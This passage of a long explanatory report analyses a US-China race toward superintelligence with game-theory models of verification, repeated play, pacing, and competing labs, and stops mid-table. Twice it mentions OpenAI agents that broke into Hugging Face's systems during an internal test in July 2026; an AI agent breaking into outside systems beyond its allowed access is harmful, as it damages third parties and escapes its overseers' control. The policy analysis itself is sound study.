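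The first claim is only partly convincing. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but companies also use such data centres to train and run commercial models. The route to ASI also doesn't have to begin with a separate project. If ASI comes from AI systems doing AI research, much of the work may look like ordinary use of a commercial product.

The second claim is true of ASI itself, but inspectors would have to examine the chips, data centres and models that might produce it. The economy and the armed forces use these widely. Separate buildings would help, as separate launch sites helped with missiles. Verifying a ban on very large training runs in dedicated data centres might therefore work somewhat like nuclear inspections. A ban on all research that could lead to ASI would be much closer to the dead zone.

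Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to tolerate more exposure because a race to ASI would be so harmful. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state is less tempted to exploit what its inspectors learn if conflict would harm it more. But both governments would have to see the danger this way.

### Watching chips and computations

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification says governments would want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do. Some verification methods need little or no help from the country under suspicion. Others, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), require its permission or special rules for advanced hardware.

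Spies and satellites can give a government a rough picture of a rival's data centres and power supply. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these methods can't reliably show what the computers are doing. According to the report, governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It rates systems to detect AI emergencies as only a "maybe" on a similar timetable.

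Proving that something does not exist is especially hard. A country can show inspectors every declared data centre and still have another hidden in a mountain. Inspectors can narrow the possibilities by counting chips, since each chip they find in a declared data centre is one that a secret project can't use. But this works only if they know how many chips the country has, and it may have made some in secret.

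For the declared data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a way to show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation itself:

1. Devices in the data centre's network turn the data that pass through them into short codes, called cryptographic commitments, and send the codes to the other country. The codes don't reveal the data, but they make it possible to check later that nobody has changed them.
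2. The data centre's owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the codes, and runs the other country's secret tests to see whether the computation broke any rules.
4. Both countries receive the result, but neither sees the other's data or tests.

Inspectors would also have to check the equipment and monitor it continuously, so that nobody could connect a hidden cable or computer. If all this worked, the inspecting country would learn little except whether its rival was complying. This would be close to the case in which Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible.

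The codes could also come from the AI chips. Some recent chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. Adding new monitoring features to chips would take several years, and neither government could check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Simpler, older manufacturing methods would be enough to make them, so the two countries could build them together. It is still unclear how difficult and expensive it would be to install them everywhere.

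Such a system would have to withstand attacks from the governments with the most to gain by breaking it. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The connections that carry evidence to inspectors would also give attackers new ways in.

### What new training methods could undo

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case for easy detection would weaken if developers could train ASI across many scattered data centres, or with much less computing power. Satellite images of scattered centres might show only ordinary-looking buildings, and a project that used much less computing power might not need unusually large ones.

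Harack and colleagues assume that both changes will happen. Their scheme can still work because it monitors computations rather than looking for large buildings, but inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They might eventually need to cover powerful gaming chips too, which are far more numerous.

Better algorithms would also make every gap in the system more dangerous. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if inspectors can monitor 80% of its rival's computing power perfectly and the rest not at all. If algorithms became five times as efficient, the unmonitored fifth could do as much as all the rival's computers could do before. An agreement that was safe when the two countries signed it could become unsafe without either of them adding a chip. (How quickly each side could detect and answer a violation matters as well.)

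### What exists so far

By mid-2026, engineers were testing parts of such a system on a small scale. The hardware firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. In the pilot, devices copy network traffic, and a checker repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo has a stake in the field's success, but it describes this work as pilots and components, not a finished system.

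| Task | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Satellites and spies can find the largest | Reliably finding small or hidden ones |
| Counting chips | Partial tracking | A complete count that includes older chips |
| Checking computations | Confidential computing on some chips, and pilots on a few racks | A system that covers whole countries and that both governments trust |
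| Testing secret data | Software that can keep data private | A neutral data centre for rival governments |

Many people inside the industry agree that the tools aren't ready. In a July 2026 petition, employees of the leading AI companies said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked only for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one.

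The break-in at Hugging Face that month suggests that companies also have trouble monitoring their own computers. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own internal tests. OpenAI could presumably have found out sooner by watching more closely, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring is impossible. But during those days, even an honest report from the company to a government about what its systems were doing would have been wrong.

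With the tools available in 2026, a government that needs to be only 11% sure its rival has stopped might reasonably stop based on satellite images and intelligence reports. One that needs to be 90% sure would probably have to wait for a verification system that so far exists only in parts, or for its rival to change its behaviour in a way that is convincing without such a system.

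## What changes when each side can watch and respond

In most of the models so far, each country chooses once. If each can watch the other for years and respond, a government tempted to break a promise has to weigh what it would gain now against what its rival would do next.

### How repetition can sustain cooperation

Suppose that the United States and China play the Prisoner's Dilemma every year, with no known end, and that the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are amounts and not just ranks. Each follows *grim trigger*, a rule of holding back until the other country races and then racing forever. A country that races first gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 every year after that (2 instead of 3), so racing first is worthwhile only if the game will probably end soon.

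If δ is the chance that the game continues for another year, holding back is the better choice when

δ > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is one half here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this chance the "shadow of the future". A government that simply cares less about later years behaves as if δ were lower.

Under a general result called the Folk theorem, if players are patient enough, threats of this kind can support almost any pattern of play that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. Those patterns include both permanent restraint and permanent racing, so repetition makes cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma but not certain. Each government still needs some reason to think that the other is following the cooperative rule, much as in a stag hunt.

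Grim trigger is also dangerous when governments make mistakes, since one false alarm ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is more forgiving. It starts by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. It won two tournaments between computer programs in the early 1980s, but finished fourteenth out of fifty in a close repeat of the contest about twenty years later.

These rules fail in theory if both players know when the game will end. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Since both expect this, they also have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Real people usually cooperate for much longer than it predicts. One explanation is that a player who thinks its rival might be following tit for tat has a reason to keep cooperating until near the end, even if the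 rival is purely selfish.

### A prize that ends the game

The Folk theorem is hard to apply to superintelligence mainly because a threat to race later won't deter a country that expects to have won by then. Abraham and colleagues address this problem in a second version of their RAND model, in which two countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace in each of many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which has probability p, each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI and chooses again. If AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of their one-shot model, where A is the payoff for finishing first, B the payoff for finishing second, c the shared loss from haste, and x the chance that a cautious country beats one that accelerates.

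The interim return is C when both countries keep to the baseline pace, D when both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to fix its pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the left side is positive, so restraint lasts only if a careful country earns more in the meantime than one that accelerates alone. That seems unlikely when faster developers have better products to sell.

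Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both follow grim trigger. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, restraint lasts if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If the interim returns are the same at every pace, this becomes

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The one-shot condition for restraint was the same, but without the factor 1 − p. A country that cheats is certain to bear the cost c eventually, because both countries accelerate from then on. But it has better than even odds of winning only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats, before its rival has responded. The next table applies the new condition to the earlier examples, where A = 10 and x = 0.3.

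| B, payoff for second place | c, cost of haste | One-shot game | Restraint can last if the chance of AGI per round is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 62.5% |
| −10 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 25% |
| −10 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | Stag hunt | Any chance |

So restraint can now last in three games where racing had been dominant. A round is the time a country needs to notice and respond to a rival's acceleration. Suppose AGI had a 70% chance of arriving within a year. In the first example, restraint would fail if a round took a year, but it could last if a round took a month, because the chance of AGI arriving in each round would be only about 10%.

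The model makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it probably is, because it assumes p is the same whether or not the countries hurry. Cheating would probably make AGI arrive sooner, so the limits in the table should be compared with the chance that AGI arrives while a country is cheating.

The interim returns can also matter more than they seem to. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds without it. Suppose both would earn just 0.1 more per round by accelerating together than by holding back together. Over nine rounds they would gain 0.9, which almost cancels a loss of 1 and is enough to make restraint fail in the first example. A long wait for AGI favours restraint only if holding back is at least as profitable as accelerating in the meantime.

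Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result for a race already under way. In ordinary business races, two firms facing uncertainty can both decide to wait, because waiting avoids the cost of a mistake. In an AGI race, however, a country that waits still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong. The catastrophe lowers the country's payoff whether it deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the country compares the two, and even an enormous danger doesn't slow the race. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Tan also expects the race to continue despite smaller disasters, because the winner would still take everything.

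If a country can't influence its rival, it faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or stops, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and says this is the main difference from the RAND model. If one country's stopping would lead the other to stop too, stopping removes the danger, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

### The point beyond which neither side goes

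At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

In this model, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop. Stopping is permanent, and in the basic version the other firm sees it immediately. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. While either firm is still developing, that risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

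A firm with no rival to worry about would compare two rates. If another month of development would raise its profits by 2% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, it should continue. Once the chance of disaster exceeds 2%, it should stop. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to define a ceiling, the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop even if it knew that the rival would advance no further. They show that neither firm goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium:

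1. Suppose one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the ceiling. Further development isn't worth the risk, so the second firm stops too.
2. Now suppose both reach the ceiling together. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this, will be the only firm still developing, and will therefore stop.
3. The best that a firm could hope for by continuing is that its rival stays where it is. Even then it would do worse than by stopping, so it stops.

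Backward induction prevents cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, but here it ends the race, because a firm at the ceiling doesn't want to exploit a rival that has stopped. It only needs to know that if it stops, the other firm will too.

A race that ends can still be extremely dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the firm with better technology gets a larger share of the market, and the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. With one set of numbers, both firms develop for about 3.5 units of time before stopping, with a 78% chance of disaster before then. If market share didn't depend on who was ahead, they would stop after about 1 unit, and the chance would be 22%. The stopping point reflects what is profitable for competing firms, and both would be better off stopping earlier.

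The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the systems already built stay dangerous, firms respond to how fast the danger is growing rather than how great it is. A severe but steady risk then gives them no reason to stop, since they would face it even if they stopped. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage can prolong the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything have less to protect.

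### When news travels slowly

Suppose there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If one firm stops first, its rival gets further ahead and the danger continues until the rival learns of the decision and stops too.

In one example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Measured against a firm's current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18, stopping at the same time as the rival is worth 10, and stopping when the rival never finds out is worth 0.74. A firm does better to stop first than to race forever if the rival takes less than 15 units on average to find out. Disaster would usually come much sooner than that, but safety is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the rival finding out in time is enough to make stopping first the better choice.

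If the delay is longer, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although disaster is then certain. Neither firm gains by stopping alone. (Both stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes the worst outcome possible without making it inevitable.)

With shorter news delays, the firms face a war of attrition, in which each tries to outlast the other even though holding out hurts both. Each would like to stop second because that leaves it with slightly better technology. Faster news shrinks this advantage but doesn't change the danger of continuing. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the news delay. Better monitoring can therefore make the race safer even if monitoring is still far from perfect.

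### Trust, and why more transparency can hurt

A firm may also doubt that its rival would respond sensibly to the news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. How far each firm trusts the other to be rational then determines what can happen. With the numbers from the last example and an average delay of 2 units, their formulas give these zones:

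| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Can stop together, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the last zone, the chance of an endless race falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm believes its rival is 50% likely to be rational, two rational firms will race forever at most 4.4% of the time.

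These requirements are low because the example assumes a high risk of disaster. If the risk per unit of time were 40% lower, a firm would need about 38% confidence in its rival for any outcome other than an endless race to be possible. As in the one-shot stag hunt, the two sides need the least trust when both believe the danger is greatest.

More transparency can make stopping easier or harder, depending on how the firms try to stop. They can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If each firm learns sooner what the other is doing, stopping first becomes more attractive, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But breaking an agreement to stop together also becomes less risky. A firm can keep going past the agreed date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the proof comes quickly, the firm has risked little and gained a small lead,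 but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, both can stop together on a known date. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, both firms are too tempted to wait for proof, so they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is shorter than 0.56, a firm is willing to stop first, so restraint is possible again.

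This is a warning for governments that plan to stop at the same moment and check on each other afterwards, but it is not a general argument against verification. In this example, faster news makes things worse only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at between 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never removes the possibility of stopping together.

Doubts about a rival's rationality helped cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player suspects that its rival may be more cooperative than a purely selfish player would be. They hurt cooperation here because the player suspects instead that its rival may be too reckless to stop.

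### Choosing a speed

Governments and companies can restart a paused programme, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can do this. A threat to resume could make an earlier stop possible, but it could also keep a race going past the ceiling. Their next paper lets firms change speed at any time.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop their technology at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. Safety research and institutional preparation advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology stays within what safety can handle. Once it gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the gap. The firms can therefore avoid all danger by *pacing*, which means advancing together at speed g.

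Two numbers describe the temptation to go faster. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance together, profits grow at the rate α − β. A racing firm moves faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. These give two cutoffs:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together.
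- (1 − g)α is the extra profit growth that one firm gets by racing instead of pacing, whatever its rival does.

The firms compare these cutoffs with the *effective hazard*, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. It is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing as harmful as the changing risk does. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

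Below 0.5, both firms race and can't sustain permanent pacing, because the danger is so low that both make more money, on average, by racing together than by pacing together. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times no longer is.

For comparison, the next table shows the payoffs when two level firms each choose once whether to race or pace forever, without responding to each other. The calculation uses the model's profit formula, but it extends the model and is not a published result. It uses a discount rate of 3, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their example, and assumes that the hazard is constant once capability is ahead of safety.

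| Hazard | T: it alone races | R: both pace | P: both race | S: it alone paces | One-time game | If the firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Only pacing |

When the hazard is 0.9, a firm that could race unnoticed forever would get 0.42 instead of 0.40. But if its rival responds at once by racing too, it gets only 0.34. The rival's ability to respond removes the temptation to race and turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a problem of trust. It doesn't help in a Deadlock, because the threat of a rival racing doesn't deter a firm that would rather race anyway.

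### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

In the middle region, a firm may still be right to race, because it can't reach the better equilibrium by itself. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader level with safety, while its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader can slow to the safe pace of 0.5 until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time and involves no danger.

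The value of the leader's slowdown depends on what both firms do once the rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured against its initial profit, which is less than the 0.3448 it would have gotten by racing from the start. The leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If both firms pace instead, the slowdown is worth about 0.370.

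Slowing down and racing are close in value, so a small change in the danger can reverse the leader's choice. If the hazard were a constant 1.2, slowing down against a rival that never stopped racing would be worth about 0.322 to the leader, and racing from the start 0.313. The leader would then slow down for a while even with no hope of cooperation. This is why always racing stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff.

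A leading country might reject pacing because it would have to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or pauses at a point of its own choosing. If the United States were the leader, it would have to let China catch up. Washington might prefer a plan that kept the American lead, but that is not the plan that sustains pacing in this model.

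Firms also will not always wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause only if capability is less than about 0.06 ahead of safety. If both race, they reach that gap in 0.12 units of time. After that, the wait would be so long and dangerous that both do better to keep racing. An agreement to slow down may therefore be possible only briefly after capability gets ahead of safety.

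Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the safe speed is closer to full speed, so a firm gives up less by keeping to it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 allowed both outcomes before, but it would now be well above the upper cutoff, where only pacing survives.

### Models that the rival cannot see

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that has promised to pace can secretly race during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't remove.

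Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. In between, there is a longest lag that it can survive. For a constant hazard, with the same α, β, g and discount rate as before, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Rise in a racing firm's profit from its own progress during that lag |
|---|---|---|
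| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 101% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |

When the danger is only a little above the lower cutoff, hiding even a modest advance is enough to make cheating worthwhile. When the danger is greater, the firms can tolerate much more secrecy. Secrecy also keeps racing possible where it would otherwise disappear, since both firms racing is an equilibrium at any level of danger if there is a lag. (For this result, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which doesn't require every threat to be believable.)

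One proposal is to place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside companies to report on models before release. Others would then learn about new models sooner, without companies having to release unfinished ones. Rival governments might refuse such evaluators for the same reasons they refuse other inspections.

The model may understate the need for them, because it assumes that a hidden AI system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. And if AI systems speed up AI research, a company benefits from its best system well before customers can use it.

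### From firms to governments

Both papers are about profit-maximising firms. Fudenberg and Koh say in *Racing to Ruin* that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China, and they make a similar suggestion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Neither paper works out a version for countries.

Some of the changes would favour restraint. In both models, disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A government would presumably also care about the deaths of its citizens, which would make racing less attractive to it than to a firm.

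The most doubtful assumption is that a lead never becomes decisive. A firm that falls behind in these models earns less, but it can keep developing and can always punish a rival that cheats. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the other, the threat of later racing would do little to deter cheating. The RAND model allows for this because the arrival of AGI ends the game. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's models to the two governments requires assuming that any decisive lead is far enough away for each side to notice cheating and respond first.

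Each government must also be able to control how fast its companies develop AI and tell a real slowdown from a fake one. In *Racing to Ruin*, it must be able to stop permanently, but no government can promise that its successors will not resume. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two sides must agree on how much capability current safety methods can handle. If Washington thought a new model was safe and Beijing did not, each could believe it was keeping to the agreement while the other was breaking it.

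### When racing is still the rational choice

Once two countries can respond to each other, racing is rational if restraint wouldn't change the rival's behaviour, or would change it too late. A government could reasonably think this if its rival was determined to win, couldn't see a slowdown, or might finish before anyone could react. Racing is also rational for both if they think the danger is too small to justify slowing down. Otherwise, a government that races may be giving up a better outcome it could have reached by slowing down and watching for a response.

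The answer can change as the race goes on. Roussel and colleagues model only a single round, but they expect that in a longer game pausing would be rational until getting ahead of the rival is worth more than further safety work. If both sides can foresee that point, restraint may fail before they reach it. In the first RAND example, restraint lasts only while the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 62.5%. Suppose each round is a year, and both governments know the chance will pass that limit in 2032 and stay above it. Both will race in 2032 whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to hold back in 2031. By backward induction, the same is true of every earlier year, and restraint fails from the start.

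Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive weakens this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about similar cases, each player would have to calculate exactly when cooperation would stop being in its interest, and know that the other had done the same, for the argument to hold. Faster monitoring also supports cooperation, because it shortens the rounds and so lowers the chance that AGI arrives before a country can respond.

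But governments that fear catastrophe enough don't face this problem. If the cost of haste in that example were 3 instead of 1, each country would prefer to hold back even in the last round, as long as the other did, so restraint would not have to unravel in earlier rounds. Threats to race later can sustain an agreement for a while, but one that must last until superintelligence is close needs both governments to want restraint even when there is no time left to punish cheating.

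## States, laboratories and the number of competitors

In the two-country tables, the United States is a single player that chooses how fast to go. In practice, each American and Chinese company chooses its own speed. Companies and their governments can be playing different games over the same technology.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the earliest formal model of an AI race, and its competitors are teams instead of countries. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

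A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of *enmity*. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, a team that drops every precaution makes up half the distance between the least and the most capable team.

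The derivation is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams all choose the safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

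s = μ/(en).

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first AI, none of which knows its own capability or its rivals'. In the model, μ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. The enmity e is how much each team minds a rival winning, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. If μ is smaller, the teams cut corners until the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The result is much like a Prisoner's Dilemma. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25, although each would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions.

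Adding teams makes this worse because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
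| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These levels of enmity are high for anyone who fears extinction. An e of 1 means that defeat is no better than disaster, which corresponds to a C of 0 in the later model of Roussel and colleagues. A team that considers disaster ten times as bad as defeat, relative to victory, has an e of 0.1. Five such teams that knew each other's capabilities would face a 12% chance of disaster instead of 67%.

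### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row of the table, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public and the second team is close behind, even a very strong leader lowers its safety until overtaking it would be too dangerous to be worthwhile. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%.

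The relative difference grows as skill becomes more important. With two teams and e at 1, doubling μ from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of disaster from 8% to 2% if capabilities are private, but only from 23% to 12% if they are public. Public knowledge can also reduce the risk, as when μ is 1 and e is 0.5, where it lowers the chance of disaster for two teams from 56% to 42%.

These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in a race between two states. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how reliably the better score wins. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information is more dangerous than private information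 only in highly decisive races, because in other races discovering a large gap between them slows the states down more than discovering a small one speeds them up.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, public information becomes riskier than private information once m passes 6, though even then the difference may not matter much. With that example's numbers, their formulas give a risk of about 49% in the extreme case where the better score always wins, whether capabilities are public or private.

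Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with cases from the Cold War.

| | The rival seems close | The rival seems far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are secret** | Little risk: South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the missile race of the late 1950s |
| **Capabilities are public** | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Little risk: states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

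In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped that the United States would give up, but it built faster. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information could have prevented some of this buildup. But these are four chosen cases, and the missile race was about how many weapons the two sides built, not how carefully they built them. The closest parallel to ASI may be the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because its scientists didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

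These models don't count against inspections in general, because they concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas an agreement requires knowing whether the rival is keeping to it. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, a system that reported only violations would avoid most of the danger. But American and Chinese companies already publish test scores that show how close they are to each other, so the two countries have much of the dangerous knowledge about capability and little of what they would need to verify an agreement.

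In the model so far, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous. A state's precautions then do less to make its own victory safe, and some of their benefit goes to its rival. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, two states that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's AI is dangerous, provided they were already cutting corners in that case.

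### When there are too many firms for the race to pay

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

The number of firms also has a critical level, above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative but firms keep racing. Below that level, each firm can expect to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger. Wioletta Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the authors' university, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's "suicide region" rests on the same reasoning.

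Market structure can therefore change the game. If the alternative to racing is that nobody builds AGI, firms with few competitors have preferences like those in Deadlock, because a ban would leave them worse off. When there are many competitors, every firm would gain from a ban that held. The chance of catastrophe differs between the two cases only because competition changes how the firms behave.

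In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety. Limits on computing power can therefore make AGI less safe in such a market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in having fewer competitors, in firms that can credibly commit to caution, and in a cautious public AI project that would encourage private firms to slow down. A public project adds a competitor, though, so it helps only if it is more careful than the firms it competes with.

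### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between a race and an agreement. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses a fixed share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the labs can't change speed in response to each other.

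A slower takeoff gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a lab's chance of winning, and a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises it from 33% to 55%.

Gan asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make the industry before a lab accepted it. The answer takes three steps:

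1. The month costs the lab 0.25% of its value because its profits come later.
2. It costs another 2.5% because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. The total is 2.75%.
3. The delay makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. The benefit to the industry must therefore be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If a common rule sets one speed for every lab, delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and the whole benefit counts. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it makes the industry just 0.25% safer.

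A racing lab thus has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to win, and it ignores the danger it creates for the others. The middle rows of the next table each remove one of these reasons. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
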